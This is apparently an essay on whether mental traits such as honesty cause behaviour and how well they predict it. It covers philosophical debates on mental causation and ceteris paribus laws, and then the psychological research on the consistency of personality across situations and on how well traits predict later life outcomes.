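4. No event has more than one sufficient cause at a given time, unless its causes overdetermine it.
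5. Therefore, mental causes are identical with physical causes.

Two assassins overdetermine a death if their bullets hit the victim at the same moment and either bullet alone would have killed him. The third premise is that Maria's mind and brain did not overdetermine her finger movements in this way, as independent causes that would each have been enough alone.

If causes are events, Davidson would accept the conclusion, since he thought that Maria's decision is a physical event. But if causes are instances of properties, as Kim thought, the conclusion is that deciding to report a refund is a physical property, which Davidson denied. Anyone who also denies this but accepts the second, third and fourth premises must give up the first and say that mental properties have no physical effects.

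Árnadóttir and Crane reject the fourth premise. They compare mental and physical causes to a statue and the clay it is made of. When the statue falls and dents the floor, the clay dents it too. The statue and the clay are distinct causes, but they are not independent in the way two assassins are, because nobody could take away the clay and leave the statue to do the damage. Sara Bernstein (2016) replies that pointing out this difference does little to explain why an effect should have two sufficient causes at all.

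The fourth premise still looks like the weakest. The argument applies to every property that scientists can't reduce to physics, so if it rules out decisions as causes, it probably rules out erosion and infection too. Most people are more confident that infections cause fevers than that no event has two sufficient causes.

Kim originally put the point in terms of explanation, claiming that no event can have more than one complete and independent explanation. Davidson replied that physical and psychological explanations answer different questions. If Maria says she raised her hand because activity in her brain made her muscles contract, she has explained the movement but not the action. To explain why she was *waving*, she has to mention the friend she wanted to greet. Similarly, the paperweight's shape and mass explain different things about the dent.

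Davidson's strategy works well for actions, which are what trait words mostly predict. It works less well where a mental state seems to explain something purely bodily. Maria's worry about the auditors might give her a headache, but the headache is not an action that her worry makes reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the strategy doesn't yet cover such cases.

### Does supervenience bring strict laws back?

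Davidson needed the mental to depend on the physical, but this dependence may be too strong for his theory. Let *P* be a complete physical description of Maria's decision, and let *M* be the property of being a decision to report a refund. If any event physically just like hers must also be mentally just like hers, then every event that fits *P* has *M*, without exception. That looks like the kind of psychophysical law Davidson said could not exist.

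In 1993 Davidson replied that the same mental change may go with different physical changes in different people. This is true, but it seems only to increase the number of strict laws. If *P*₁ in Maria and *P*₂ in her brother both guarantee *M*, there are two strict laws instead of one.

He also said that he meant only *weak* supervenience, which compares events within a single possible world (one way things might have been). *Strong* supervenience compares events across different possible worlds. Kim saw a dilemma here. Weak supervenience allows a world physically identical to ours in which Maria's counterpart decides to keep the money, or has no thoughts at all. So we can't use it to work out what would have happened if Maria had decided differently, which we need to know to say that her decision made a difference. Strong supervenience excludes such worlds, but appears to imply that there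 are strict laws.

William Child suggests that the supposed laws would be so detailed that each might apply only once. A law needs repeated instances that can confirm it, so these may not count as laws. But any strict law that allowed for every possible interference would also be extremely detailed. Cynthia and Graham Macdonald accept that the laws exist but say nobody can state them. This makes Davidson's claim one about human ignorance, when he seems to have meant something stronger. Davidson's best suggestion was that the dependence of mental on physical properties is itself hedged, though it is unclear whether materialists would find that strong enough. McLaughlin, in *A dilemma for anomalous monism* (2015), concludes that Kim's dilemma is a false one, but that a related one remains serious and unresolved.

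The answer matters little to someone trying to predict what Maria will do. Even a strict law would not help her colleagues if it applied only to people in exactly her total physical state.

### What makes an event a decision?

Hemmo and Shenker, in *A Dilemma for Davidson's Anomalous Monism*, accept that supervenience is compatible with the absence of strict mental laws. They object to Davidson's claim that events are mental or physical only under a description. On their reading, his events in themselves have only a place, a time, causes and effects, so they ask what makes it true that one event is a pain and another isn't.

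One argument contrasts pains with a set of events picked at random. We can tell whether an event belongs to the random set only by checking a list of its members. But we know immediately whether we are in pain, so something other than a list must make pains belong together.

If descriptions pick out features that events already have, then being a pain is the same thing as having a certain place in space, time and the network of causes. Since physicists study space, time and causes, mental kinds then seem to be physical kinds, which is the reduction Davidson wanted to avoid. The other possibility is that nothing about the events settles how to group them, so something outside each event has to group them. Hemmo and Shenker call this a "descriptor". But then the world contains both events and descriptors, and Davidson's monism has become a form of dualism.

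Davidson might accept much of the first option. He already thought that we define mental concepts partly by causes and effects, and he might say that the pattern of causes is real even though nobody can state it in the vocabulary of physics. Hemmo and Shenker would answer that this is still a reduction, whether or not anyone can write it down.

They also argue that a reductionist can explain why mental kinds follow no strict laws. Physicists can group the possible arrangements of molecules in a gas by temperature and pressure, and the groups then change in regular ways. If they instead grouped the arrangements by whether the number of molecules in the left half of the container is prime, they would find no useful regularity. Both groupings are entirely physical, so honesty might be a physical property even if there are no strict laws about it.

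### Predicting conduct and changing it

Mental properties might predict behaviour very well even if they don't cause it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epiphenomenalism* describes the view that a sharp pain doesn't make us wince, because the brain process that causes the pain also causes the wince. A dentist who held this view could still predict winces from pains, but she would expect her patients to wince as before if she removed the pain and left the brain process untouched.

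On Davidson's view, no one can change a mental property without changing something physical. But a causally irrelevant property could still mislead people who tried to use it to change behaviour. If the singers with the most beautiful voices in an opera company were also the ones who could hold a loud note at the pitch that breaks a glass, beauty would predict breakages very well. If a teacher then made another singer's voice more beautiful, its sound would have to change, but perhaps only by gaining a gentler vibrato, which wouldn't break a glass.

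Beliefs do not seem to be like this. Payroll could tell Maria by letter, by telephone or in French that the second payment is really a bonus, and in each case she would probably drop her email. These messages affect her ears, eyes and brain in different ways, but they all change what she believes about the payment. John Campbell has developed this general idea into an account of mental causation, drawing on James Woodward's theory that causes are, roughly, things one can change in order to change something else. Kim could still insist that only her brain states cause what she does, but someone who wants to influence Maria has good reason to think about her beliefs.

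It is harder to say the same of honesty, because nobody can make a person more honest by sending a letter. An employer who finds that honesty scores predict which employees report overpayments might decide to run a course in honesty. The correlation alone doesn't show that the course will increase reports, just as the correlation in the opera company doesn't show that lessons in beauty will break more glasses. Researchers who alter a language model's internal states to change its conduct face the same problem. The employer would learn more by trying to raise honesty in several quite different ways and checking whether reports increased each time.

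## Can a generalisation with exceptions support predictions?

Davidson accepted hedged generalisations in psychology, but it isn't obvious that they have any definite content. One example is the claim that honest people return excess change, other things being equal. Suppose a cashier hands a customer a £20 note when she owes £10. Without the hedge, the claim is false, because some honest customers never count their change. As with Maria's refund, nobody could list everything else that might prevent an honest customer from returning the money. So a speaker may instead say that honest people return excess change unless something interferes. But if anything can count as interference, this means only that honest people return it unless they don't, which is also true of dishonest people.

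The philosopher Marc Lange posed this dilemma in 1993 about scientific laws in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) recounts his example of a woman who says she can run a four-minute mile. When she fails, she explains that she meant "except on this track". When she fails again, she adds "except on sunny Tuesdays in March". After a few such exceptions, it is clear that her claim never committed her to anything.

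Some hedges are harmless. A heated metal bar expands in proportion to the rise in temperature, unless someone is hammering on its ends. Earman and Roberts (1999) point out in *Ceteris Paribus, There Is No Problem of Provisos* that physicists can write "if there is no external stress on the bar" into this law, so the hedge only saves them from stating the condition. Nobody knows how to write the equivalent condition into a generalisation about how honest customers behave.

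### Fodor on exceptions outside physics

Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, argued that exceptions are normal in every science except basic physics. One of his examples was Gresham's law, which predicts that when two coins have the same face value, people will spend the one with less silver and keep the other. People have paid one another with strings of wampum, dollar bills and cheques, which have almost nothing physical in common. Economists can still generalise about payments, including future ones, and Fodor saw no reason to deny that such generalisations are laws.

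Fodor thought that exceptions arise because very different physical states can count as the same psychological or economic state. Two honest people who notice an extra £10 may have quite different brains. In most such brains, physical laws lead from noticing the money to handing it back, but in a few they produce a different result, perhaps because of a small stroke. The physical laws still hold in those cases. Psychologists could remove the exceptions by giving every type of brain its own law, but then they would have no generalisations about honest people.

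This explains why a true psychological law would have exceptions, but it doesn't help anyone tell a true law from a false one that somebody keeps making excuses for. In 1991 Fodor looked for a test that would. A *realiser* of honesty is any physical state that amounts to being honest. A *completer* is a further condition that, together with the realiser, guarantees that the person returns the change, although neither would guarantee it alone. For one customer, the completer might be that she has counted the money, feels well and has time to queue. The simplest test would be whether every realiser of honesty has a completer.

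Fodor did not adopt this test, because Stephen Schiffer had just argued in *Ceteris paribus laws* that psychological laws would fail it. A mental state has so many possible realisers that some of them probably have no completer. For example, an honest man might have a brain state that would not guarantee that he hands back change, whatever we added to his circumstances. Fodor answered that the law can still hold despite this exception if the man's brain state has completers for many other laws about honesty, such as that honest people keep their promises and own up to mistakes.

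Peter Mott soon found a counterexample to Fodor's test: the supposed law that thirsty people eat salt, other things being equal. Perhaps no realiser of thirst has a completer for eating salt, but each has completers for many genuine laws about thirst, so the salt law passes. Arnold Silverberg suggested adding that sufficiently many realisers must have completers for the law in question. Earman and Roberts find this promising, but they agree with Silverberg that "sufficiently many" is as vague as "other things being equal". They think that making it precise would take at least a sketch of how psychology reduces to neuroscience. A shop manager has no such sketch, and even if she knew that the law about change was true, she couldn't tell whether the next honest customer had a completer.

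### Pietroski and Rey's cheque

Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey (1995) proposed a condition for hedged laws that doesn't require anyone to inspect brains. They compared a hedge to a cheque, which is no good without money behind it. Anyone who asserts a hedged law promises that whenever the law fails, some factor explains the failure and also explains something else. If there is no such factor, the hedge is no good.

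Suppose Tom, whom everyone considers honest, walks out with the extra £10, and it turns out that he had a migraine. The migraine also explains why he left his umbrella in the shop and missed his bus stop, so the manager can excuse the failure and keep her generalisation. If she instead blames a momentary lapse of honesty, and her only evidence for the lapse is that he kept the money, her excuse has no independent support and can't save the generalisation.

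This rule is sensible for handling excuses, but as a test of which hedged laws are true, it accepts far too many. Earman and Roberts apply it to the claim that all spherical bodies conduct electricity, other things being equal. A rubber ball doesn't conduct, but its molecular structure explains why, and also explains how the ball responds to heat. Every other exception has a similar explanation, so the claim passes, although an object's shape has nothing to do with whether it conducts. "People born in March return excess change, other things being equal" would also pass, because those who keep the money are greedy, hurried or absent-minded, and each of these explains other things they do.

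Gerhard Schurz proved that the problem is general. Pietroski and Rey's condition is almost empty, because it requires little more than that whatever happens has some independently identifiable cause. Schurz gives several examples of "laws" that would qualify, including "if a person looks to the right, she will see a kangaroo".

The condition needs to require that honesty make a difference to whether people return change. Earman and Roberts doubt that anyone could state this requirement without already relying on the idea of a hedged law. The condition also leaves open how often the law holds. The law could fail in 99 cases out of 100, provided that something such as a migraine explained each failure, so knowing that it met the condition would not help a manager predict how much cash to expect back.

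### Unfinished theories and plain statistics

Earman and Roberts conclude that philosophers should stop trying to rescue laws hedged with "other things being equal". To be respectable, they say, such a law would have to be at least roughly true in most of the situations to which people mean to apply it, and nobody should be able to produce exceptions at will. The laws of thermodynamics meet this standard. Physicists can show from the statistics of molecular motion that visible exceptions are extremely unlikely, and generations of inventors have failed to exploit the tiny ones to build a perpetual motion machine. But physicists don't usually hedge those laws with "other things being equal", whereas psychologists and economists do hedge theirs. Earman and Roberts say that for these hedged laws, nobody can specify exactly what "most of the situations" means.

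Earman and Roberts think a hedged law belongs to an unfinished theory. Someone has noticed that a generalisation mostly holds in vaguely defined circumstances, and suspects that there is a similar but more exact one. Lange had defended such laws by arguing that scientists in a field share an understanding of what counts as interference, even if they can't write it all down. Earman and Roberts reply that an astrologer can make the same defence, by claiming that time of birth determines personality, other things being equal, and adding that only a qualified astrologer can judge when other things are equal. Scientists might also change their shared understanding to fit new data without noticing.

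*Ceteris Paribus Laws in Physics* (Hüttemann, 2014) argues that physicists have established methods for dealing with disturbing factors, so they can test a hedged law without listing those factors in it. Psychologists have such methods too. To find out whether alcohol makes drivers more likely to crash, other things being equal, they can choose at random who drinks before using a driving simulator. Tiredness, poor eyesight and factors nobody has thought of will then be about equally common in both groups. Researchers can't use this method for traits such as honesty, because they can't assign traits to people at random.

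Earman and Roberts think that social scientists usually test statistical claims about named populations. Their example is Paige's study of farmers and farm workers between 1948 and 1970, which related their political activity to their economic relations with other classes, while controlling for factors such as whether progressive urban parties were nearby. A similar claim might be that, among supermarket customers in Leeds in 2026, those who score higher on an honesty questionnaire return excess change more often when the sum and the length of the queue are the same. This is a statistical regularity, like the one between height and weight, so it doesn't need a clause to allow for exceptions such as Tom's migraine. If high and low scorers return the money equally often, the claim is false.

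Such a claim supports predictions about other customers in Leeds and may help to explain what they do, but it implies nothing about customers in Glasgow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even a successful randomised experiment strongly confirms a claim only for the population the researchers sampled.

### Woodward on invariance

James Woodward is also sceptical about hedged laws, as he explains in *There is No Such Thing as a Ceteris Paribus Law* (2002), but he thinks that a generalisation can explain things without being a law. In *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences* (2000), he argued that this depends on whether it is invariant, meaning that it would continue to hold if someone intervened on the things it relates. An intervention changes one quantity in such a way that any change in a second quantity happens only because the first changed. Doctors who give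 a new drug only to their healthier patients have not intervened in this sense, because those patients might have recovered anyway. The same is true if patients recover because they are cheered up by the news that they are getting the drug.

Woodward's test differs from counting successes, as the barometer shows. Its reading predicts storms without causing them. Woodward imagines someone using a random number generator to choose a high or low reading, then nailing the dial in place. After many such settings, the readings no longer correlate with storms, so the generalisation is not invariant, however good its record was. The claim that spherical bodies conduct electricity fails in a similar way, because hammering a copper ball flat doesn't stop it conducting. Woodward's test therefore adds the requirement of relevance that was missing from Pietroski and Rey's condition.

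Invariance comes in degrees. A gardener's rule about how much taller a plant grows for each extra litre of water may hold from one litre to five and fail at fifty, because the roots rot. The rule still explains why a plant that got four litres is taller than one that got two.

It is hard to intervene cleanly on honesty. Woodward requires that it make sense to change the quantity in the same individual. He suspects that the idea of turning a raven into a kitten is incoherent, so nobody can intervene on an animal's species. People can become more honest, so honesty seems to meet this requirement. But a course in honesty may also persuade people that someone is watching them, and they might then return more change out of fear.

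A generalisation that explains behaviour may also fail to predict it in new settings. For Woodward, a generalisation can be invariant if it holds under some interventions on the quantities it mentions, even if it fails when background conditions change. A researcher might show that making people more honest leads them to return more change in Leeds supermarkets, and still not know whether it would do so at a market stall in Marrakesh. She would have to check separately which background changes the generalisation holds under.

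### A checkout with no cashier

Suppose all the evidence about excess change comes from shops with human cashiers, and a supermarket now installs machines that sometimes pay out £10 too much. Will honest customers take the extra £10 to the service desk?

If the generalisation is one of Fodor's laws, it applies to these customers too, and they will return the money if completers are present. But the manager can't tell whether the machines have removed part of the completer, such as a person to hand the money to. Pietroski and Rey would let her make the same prediction, as long as each failure turned out to have an independent explanation. If half the honest customers kept the money and each case had such an explanation, the law would still hold, but her prediction would have been wrong half the time.

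Earman and Roberts would probably tell her that she has no statistics about machines and should collect some. She may guess that the old correlation will hold, but she needs a further reason to think so. Woodward's approach suggests asking which changes the pattern has already survived. If honest customers returned extra money to both friendly and rude cashiers, in corner shops and large chains, even when they had to find someone to give it to, the machine is another change of a familiar sort. If the cashiers in the earlier cases all had to make up shortfalls from their own wages, the machine is a much bigger change, because customers may have been thinking of the cashier and not of the shop.

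Woodward's approach seems the most useful of the four to a forecaster, because it gives her a way to decide which old cases are relevant to a new one. It doesn't guarantee a correct forecast, since even after all those tests, customers might turn out to regard a machine's mistake as a stroke of luck.

### Why a good record is not enough

Lipton's *All Else Being Equal* gives the example of two playing cards propped against each other. Many such pairs may have stood up in the past, but the next pair could be outside on a windy day or on a slippery surface.

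A long record of human behaviour can mislead in the same way. Suppose a shop in a small town has given too much change to 500 customers whom their neighbours call honest, and 475 of them, or 95 per cent, brought it back. Of those 475, 200 care about the shop's losses and would have returned the money anywhere. The other 275 returned it because the cashier knows them and would have worked out who had it. The owner now opens a branch at a motorway service station, where the cashier will probably never see a customer twice. If the same 500 people were given too much change there, only 200 of them, or 40 per cent, would return it.

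The owner could not have discovered this by counting more customers in the town. Counting 50,000 instead of 500 would reduce her margin of error from about two percentage points to about a fifth of a point, but they would all still be people the cashier knows. She would do better to hire a temporary cashier from out of town and overpay 50 of the honest customers. If about 20 of them returned the money, instead of 47 or 48, she would learn for roughly £300 that being known to the cashier mattered.

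The population can also change while the setting stays the same. If a new housing estate brought in hundreds of commuters whom the cashier didn't know, the rate at the original shop would fall, even if the newcomers were just as honest as the old customers and their new neighbours said so.

### When a hedged trait claim is testable

Someone who claims that honest people return excess change, other things being equal, has made a testable claim if:

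1. She can identify honest people by something other than whether they return excess change.
2. She says which people and situations she means, and roughly how often she expects the claim to hold there.
3. She decides what will count as interference before she knows who returned the money.
4. Whenever she excuses a failure, she has evidence of the interfering factor besides the failure itself.
5. She expects less honest people in the same circumstances to return the money less often, and would give up the claim if they didn't.

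## How well do human traits predict behaviour in new situations?

Psychologists have been testing claims like "honest people return excess change" for about a century. In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave nearly 11,000 American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal when the children thought nobody would find out. In one test, the researchers secretly copied pupils' exam answers, then returned the papers with an answer key and asked the pupils to mark their own work. Any changed answer was evidence of cheating. In other tests, children could peek while doing a puzzle they were supposed to do with their eyes shut, exaggerate their results in an athletic contest, or pocket a coin that came with a game.

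In *Studies in Deceit* (1928), Hartshorne and May reported that few children were honest or dishonest in every situation. Cheating on one kind of test correlated with cheating on another at only about 0.2 on average. This correlation measures *cross-situational consistency*, the degree to which people who rank high on a behaviour in one kind of situation also rank high in others. The children behaved much more consistently when the researchers repeated nearly the same temptation. Copying from an answer key on one test correlated at close to 0.8 with copying from a key on a similar test about six months later. Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty is mostly a collection of habits tied to particular situations.

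### Mischel's ceiling

Walter Mischel reviewed this study and many others in *Personality and Assessment* (1968), the book that began the person-situation debate. He coined the term "personality coefficient" for the correlations of 0.20 to 0.30 that researchers usually found when they used personality questionnaires to predict behaviour outside the questionnaire. Correlations between behaviour in one situation and behaviour in another were not much higher. Psychologists came to treat 0.30 as the upper limit, though Richard Nisbett raised it to 0.40 in 1980, according to W. W. Norton's *The Person-Situation Debate*. If half of all employees report a double refund, predictions based on a correlation of 0.30 will be right 65 per cent of the time.

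Four decades later, Mischel wrote that researchers had been looking for personality in the wrong place. They had assumed that it would show up as a stable ranking, with the most conscientious child in one setting also the most conscientious in the next. Theodore Newcomb found early evidence against this in 1929, when he studied 51 boys in 21 situations at a summer camp. Two behaviours meant to express the same trait typically correlated at only about 0.14.

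In some of the famous experiments that psychologists cited as proof that traits are weak, the effects of situations on behaviour were correlations of about 0.40. David Funder and Daniel Ozer calculated these correlations from the published results in 1983. They were checking an inference many psychologists had made, that if traits account for so little of what people do, situations must account for the rest. In Stanley Milgram's experiments, where participants believed they were giving a stranger electric shocks, obedience correlated at about 0.42 with how close the victim was and about 0.36 with how close the experimenter was. In studies of emergencies, helping correlated at about 0.38 with the number of bystanders and about 0.39 with being in a hurry.

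The comparison is rough because experimenters choose how different the situations will be, whereas researchers who study traits mostly have to take people as they are. An experimenter who compares being alone with being in a crowd of fifty will probably find a larger effect than one who compares one bystander with two. Still, the result removes the main reason for thinking that 0.30 is embarrassingly low. Roberts, Kuncel and colleagues (2007) note in *The Power of Personality* that most effects in psychology, including those from experiments, lie between 0.10 and 0.40. This does not make predictions from traits any more accurate. If neither the trait nor the situation predicts an act well, much of the remaining variation may come from how a particular person reacts to a particular situation, or from chance and measurement error.

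### The arithmetic of averages

Seymour Epstein challenged the ceiling in another way in 1979. He argued that a single act is as poor a measure of a trait as a single exam question is of a student's knowledge of history. Epstein had students record their feelings and behaviour daily for several weeks. One day's records usually correlated with another's at less than 0.3, but when he averaged each person's records over about two weeks, the averages often correlated at 0.8 or more. This averaging, called aggregation, raises the correlations because influences peculiar to single occasions tend to cancel out.

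To see how much it helps, suppose that researchers score each person on many honest or dishonest acts, and adjust the scores so that every act has a variance of 1. Suppose also that any two acts correlate at *r*. The average of *n* acts then has a variance of (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*, which shrinks towards *r* as *n* grows. Two averages that have no acts in common still have a covariance of *r*. To get the correlation between them, divide this covariance by the variance of an average:

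correlation between two averages of *n* acts = *nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

If the aim is to predict one new act, only the predictor is an average. The covariance is again *r*, but the new act keeps its full variance of 1, so the formula becomes:

correlation between an average of *n* acts and one new act = *r*√*n* / √(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With *r* = 0.20 and *n* = 25, the two averages correlate at 5/5.8, or about 0.86. The average correlates with the single new act at 1/√5.8, or about 0.42. As *n* grows, the correlation between the averages approaches 1, but the correlation with one new act approaches only √*r*, or about 0.45.

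| Acts in each average | Correlation with another average of the same size | Correlation with one new act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| 25 | 0.86 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.44 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.45 |

Suppose that Maria's average over 25 acts puts her in the more honest half of the staff, and that scores follow the usual bell curve. Her average over the next 25 acts then has about an 83 per cent chance of also being in the upper half, but her next single act has only a 64 per cent chance. Knowing her underlying tendency perfectly would raise that figure only to 65 per cent, because a single act also depends on circumstances that her colleagues can't predict from her past acts, such as her father going into hospital that day.

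Epstein and Mischel were therefore both partly right. A correlation of 0.20 between acts is compatible with very stable differences between people, but those differences are of limited use for predicting what someone will do on one occasion.

The formulas assume that all acts vary equally, that every pair of acts correlates equally, and that people's tendencies do not change between the old acts and the new one. They hold regardless of why the acts correlate, whether from honesty or close supervision.

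### How much one person varies

William Fleeson measured both the variation and the stability of people's behaviour in daily life. Several times a day, he had people rate their current behaviour from 1 to 7 on scales for extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and intellect. This gave him a distribution of behaviour for each person, rather than the single score a questionnaire gives. He published the main results in 2001.

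Fleeson's *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* summarises evidence that a typical person's behaviour varied more from one occasion to another than people's averages differed. People's extraversion varied about as much as their happiness, which most of us think of as something that comes and goes. Someone whose extraversion averaged 5 might therefore often act at a level of 3 or 7. Yet people's averages in one week typically correlated at around 0.9 with their averages in another.

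These findings are consistent with each other, because averages of many reports correlate more strongly than single reports do. Five reports a day make 35 in a week, and if single reports correlate at 0.20, the formula for averages gives a correlation of 0.90 between two averages of 35 reports. Fleeson concluded that psychologists should use traits to predict trends, and should study how people respond to situations if they want to predict behaviour at a given moment.

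That seems right, but the figure of 0.9 is weaker evidence about new situations. Most people spend each week in much the same places, with the same colleagues and family, so their averages might stay the same partly because their circumstances do. People also rated themselves, so someone who thinks of herself as outgoing may have rated an ordinary conversation higher than a shy person would.

### Many occasions are not many situations

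Mischel and Philip Peake raised this difficulty against Epstein in 1982. At Carleton College in Minnesota, they studied 63 students using 19 measures of conscientiousness, such as getting to class and handing in work on time. When they averaged each measure over repeated occasions, as Epstein recommended, the students became quite predictable within each measure, with correlations over time of about 0.65. But the average correlation between different measures was only about 0.13. A student who reliably got to lectures on time was not much more likely than others to reliably hand in essays on time.

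The formulas above don't capture this because they apply only when every pair of acts correlates equally. Suppose that two acts correlate at 0.40 if they occur in the same kind of situation and at 0.15 if they don't. An employer who has watched 25 of Maria's acts, all involving expenses, can predict her next act involving expenses with a correlation of about 0.61. The correlation is only about 0.23 for an act of another kind, such as whether she admits to breaking a colleague's laptop. Watching her handle another thousand expense claims would raise it to about 0.24.

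The employer would do better to watch 25 acts in 25 different kinds of situation. The correlation with an act in yet another kind of situation would then be about 0.35. This record would predict expense claims less well, but almost anything else better. The numbers are invented, but in general a reference or track record that covers varied situations is better evidence about new ones than a long record of similar situations, provided that the new situation differs from the old ones no more than they differ from one another.

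### If-then profiles

The differences in how a person behaves across situations might themselves be part of that person's character. Yuichi Shoda, Mischel and Jack Wright tested this idea at a summer camp for children with behavioural problems, in a study published in 1994. Over six weeks, staff recorded more than 150 hours of each child's behaviour. They noted how often the child was aggressive, whined, complied or talked in a friendly way in five situations: when another child teased or provoked them, when another child approached them in a friendly way, and when an adult praised, warned or punished them.

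Almost everyone is more aggressive when teased than when praised, so Shoda, Mischel and Wright first compared each child with the other children in the same situation. One boy might be unusually aggressive when adults warned him but quite calm when other children teased him. Another boy, equally aggressive on average, might show the opposite pattern. Both boys would get the same trait score. The researchers instead described them with *if-then profiles*, such as "if an adult warns him, then he shouts".

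To test whether the profiles reflected more than chance, the researchers split the occasions into two sets, calculated each child's profile in both, and correlated the two. The average correlation was a little under 0.5 for verbal aggression and lower for some of the other behaviours. This is good evidence that at least some of the variation that averaging removes is a stable feature of the person. But each profile had only five points, so the correlation for any one child is unreliable. Few employers or teachers will have 150 hours of notes on one person.

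An if-then profile is also a limited guide to new situations, because it describes only situations that have already occurred. A teacher who knows that a boy shouts when adults warn him can reasonably expect him to shout when a new member of staff warns him. She can't be as sure what he will do when a referee shows him a yellow card. That depends on whether he sees the card as another adult telling him off or as part of the game. She might find out by asking him, which is also how Maria's colleagues would find out what Maria thought about the refund.

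### Life outcomes

Much of the recent research on traits concerns outcomes such as divorce, unemployment and early death rather than particular acts. Like averages, these outcomes can reflect many acts. A marriage may end after hundreds of quarrels, so a small tendency to lose one's temper has many chances to matter. But a divorce also depends on the other spouse, and a person can die early because a lorry driver fell asleep, so even a stable trait may not predict these outcomes well.

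Roberts and colleagues reviewed studies that had measured people's traits and then followed those people for years. For death, divorce and success at work, they compared personality with two widely accepted predictors, social class and intelligence. Across the studies they gathered, the average correlation with earlier death was 0.02 for low social class and 0.06 for low IQ. They concluded that personality's effects on the three outcomes were indistinguishable in size from those of class and intelligence.

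A trait can predict death as well as social class does and still be a poor guide to one person's lifespan. If half of a group dies within some period, and the group is split evenly into high and low scorers on the trait, a correlation of 0.06 corresponds to death rates of 53 per cent in one half and 47 per cent in the other. But a difference of this size can matter a lot to a government or an insurer. Roberts and colleagues compare it with the effect of taking aspirin to prevent heart attacks. The correlation there is only about 0.03, yet there were 85 fewer heart attacks in a study involving 10,845 physicians.

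Psychologists also worried that many published links between traits and outcomes were flukes. Soto (2019), in *How Replicable Are Links Between Personality Traits and Consequential Life Outcomes?*, retested 78 of them, with a median sample of 1,504 people. The traits were the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. 87 per cent of the tests found a statistically significant effect in the expected direction, though the effects were typically 77 per cent as strong as in the original studies. That is a good record for psychology, where many well-known findings have failed to replicate.

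Most of these tests did not predict later behaviour, though. The Association for Psychological Science's *New Replicability Project Bolsters Research Correlating Personality Traits and Life Outcomes* reports that members of online panels described their personalities and their lives at the same time, in surveys. Someone who likes to appear responsible could claim both to be conscientious and to drive carefully. Effects also tended to replicate more strongly when the original study had measured the outcome with a self-report survey.

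The same data provide some evidence about new populations. In *Do Links Between Personality and Life Outcomes Generalize?*, Soto (2021) used answers from 6,126 Americans to compare men with women, young adults with the wider adult population, and white people with ethnic minorities. Of 293 links that were more than trivial for men, women or both, only 33 differed meaningfully between the sexes, and none ran in opposite directions. Most links also held across age and ethnicity. But many became much weaker once Soto took the other four traits into account. For instance, agreeable people also tend to be conscientious, so an outcome that seems to go with agreeableness may really go with conscientiousness.

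A tougher test is to measure personality first, wait, and then compare people who were otherwise alike. Beck and Jackson (2022), in *A Mega-Analysis of Personality Prediction*, did this with 171,395 people from ten long-running studies. For each of 14 outcomes, including marriage, divorce, unemployment, volunteering and death, they excluded anyone who had experienced it before the personality test. They then used more than 50 background characteristics, such as income, health and loneliness, to match people who later experienced the outcome with people who had seemed about as likely to but did not.

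Of the 70 possible links between the five traits and 14 outcomes, 26 remained after the matching, and 17 met a stricter statistical standard. Most of the remaining links were small. For each extra tenth of the extraversion scale, for example, the odds that someone would move in with a partner were 6 per cent higher. If half of the people at one point on the scale moved in with a partner, about 57 per cent of those who scored higher by half the length of the scale would. Conscientiousness, which many earlier studies had linked to a longer life, did not reliably predict death across the studies as a whole, although it did in four of the eight that had the data.

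Beck and Jackson also reran the analysis with many combinations of background factors. For 38 of the 70 links, they could identify factors that changed the result. Neuroticism seemed to lower people's risk of death when the analysis adjusted for health but not age, and to raise it when the analysis adjusted for age but not health. When the analysis adjusted for most of the plausible factors, the link almost disappeared. One likely reason for the apparently lower risk is that younger people tend to be more neurotic and are less likely to die soon.

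How much the matching matters depends on the purpose of the prediction. If conscientious people live longer because they smoke less, comparing them only with people who smoke equally little hides that benefit. An insurer who knows only a customer's conscientiousness should use the unmatched figures, but a personality test will add less if the insurer already knows the customer's age, health and smoking habits. Neither set of figures proves that the trait causes the outcome, which Beck and Jackson say they did not set out to show.

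Unlike surveys taken at one time, Beck and Jackson's results support predictions about the future. Age, sex, ethnicity and social class altered relatively few of the links, and predictions showed no clear tendency to get worse over longer intervals. But most people in these studies were living ordinary lives in prosperous countries, so the results are better evidence that a link will hold for other people in similar circumstances than that it will hold for the same people after a war or a move to a very different society.

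### Broad traits and narrow questions

Stewart and colleagues (2022) point out that most of this research used very broad traits. Conscientiousness, for example, covers tidiness, punctuality, ambition and self-control, which often go together, but a person can have some without the others. If only self-control helps people avoid debt, a score that also includes tidiness will predict debt less well than a score for self-control alone. *The ways of the world?* (Stewart, Diaz and colleagues, 2024) says research on mostly Western samples indicates that links between broad traits and life outcomes replicate, but that narrower characteristics often account for them. *Leveraging a more nuanced view of personality* (Mõttus, Bates and colleagues, 2022) proposes using even single questionnaire items, each of which may capture a "nuance" of personality that the broad score hides.

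Another way to narrow a measure is to name the setting. In 2012 Jonathan Shaffer and Bennett Postlethwaite pooled studies that had used the Big Five to predict performance at work. Scores on general questionnaires correlated with performance at 0.11 on average, while scores on questionnaires that asked what people were like at work correlated at 0.24. A person who is careless at home and meticulous in the office can answer "Are you careful at work?" more easily than "Are you careful?"

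Asking about the specific behaviour can also improve prediction. The psychologists Andrew Davidson and James Jaccard asked women about contraception and checked two years later whether they had used the pill. The women's general attitude to birth control correlated with pill use at only 0.08. Their attitude to using the pill during the next two years correlated at 0.57, well above Mischel's ceiling even though it concerns one behaviour. The study measured attitudes, but the same reasoning applies to traits. Hartshorne and May had similarly found that copying from one answer key predicted copying from another far better than it predicted other kinds of dishonesty.

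To use a narrow measure, somebody has to know in advance what to ask about. An employer who worries about double refunds can ask Maria's last firm whether she reported overpayments, and would probably learn more from the answer than from an honesty questionnaire. But the answer won't help much if the problem turns out to be falsified safety records. A broad trait is a weak guide to any one of these behaviours, but it offers some guidance about all of them, including those nobody has thought to ask about. Narrow questions may also explain less. If a woman says she likes the idea of taking the pill for the next two years, she has more or less announced a plan, so we learn little about her personality when she carries it out.

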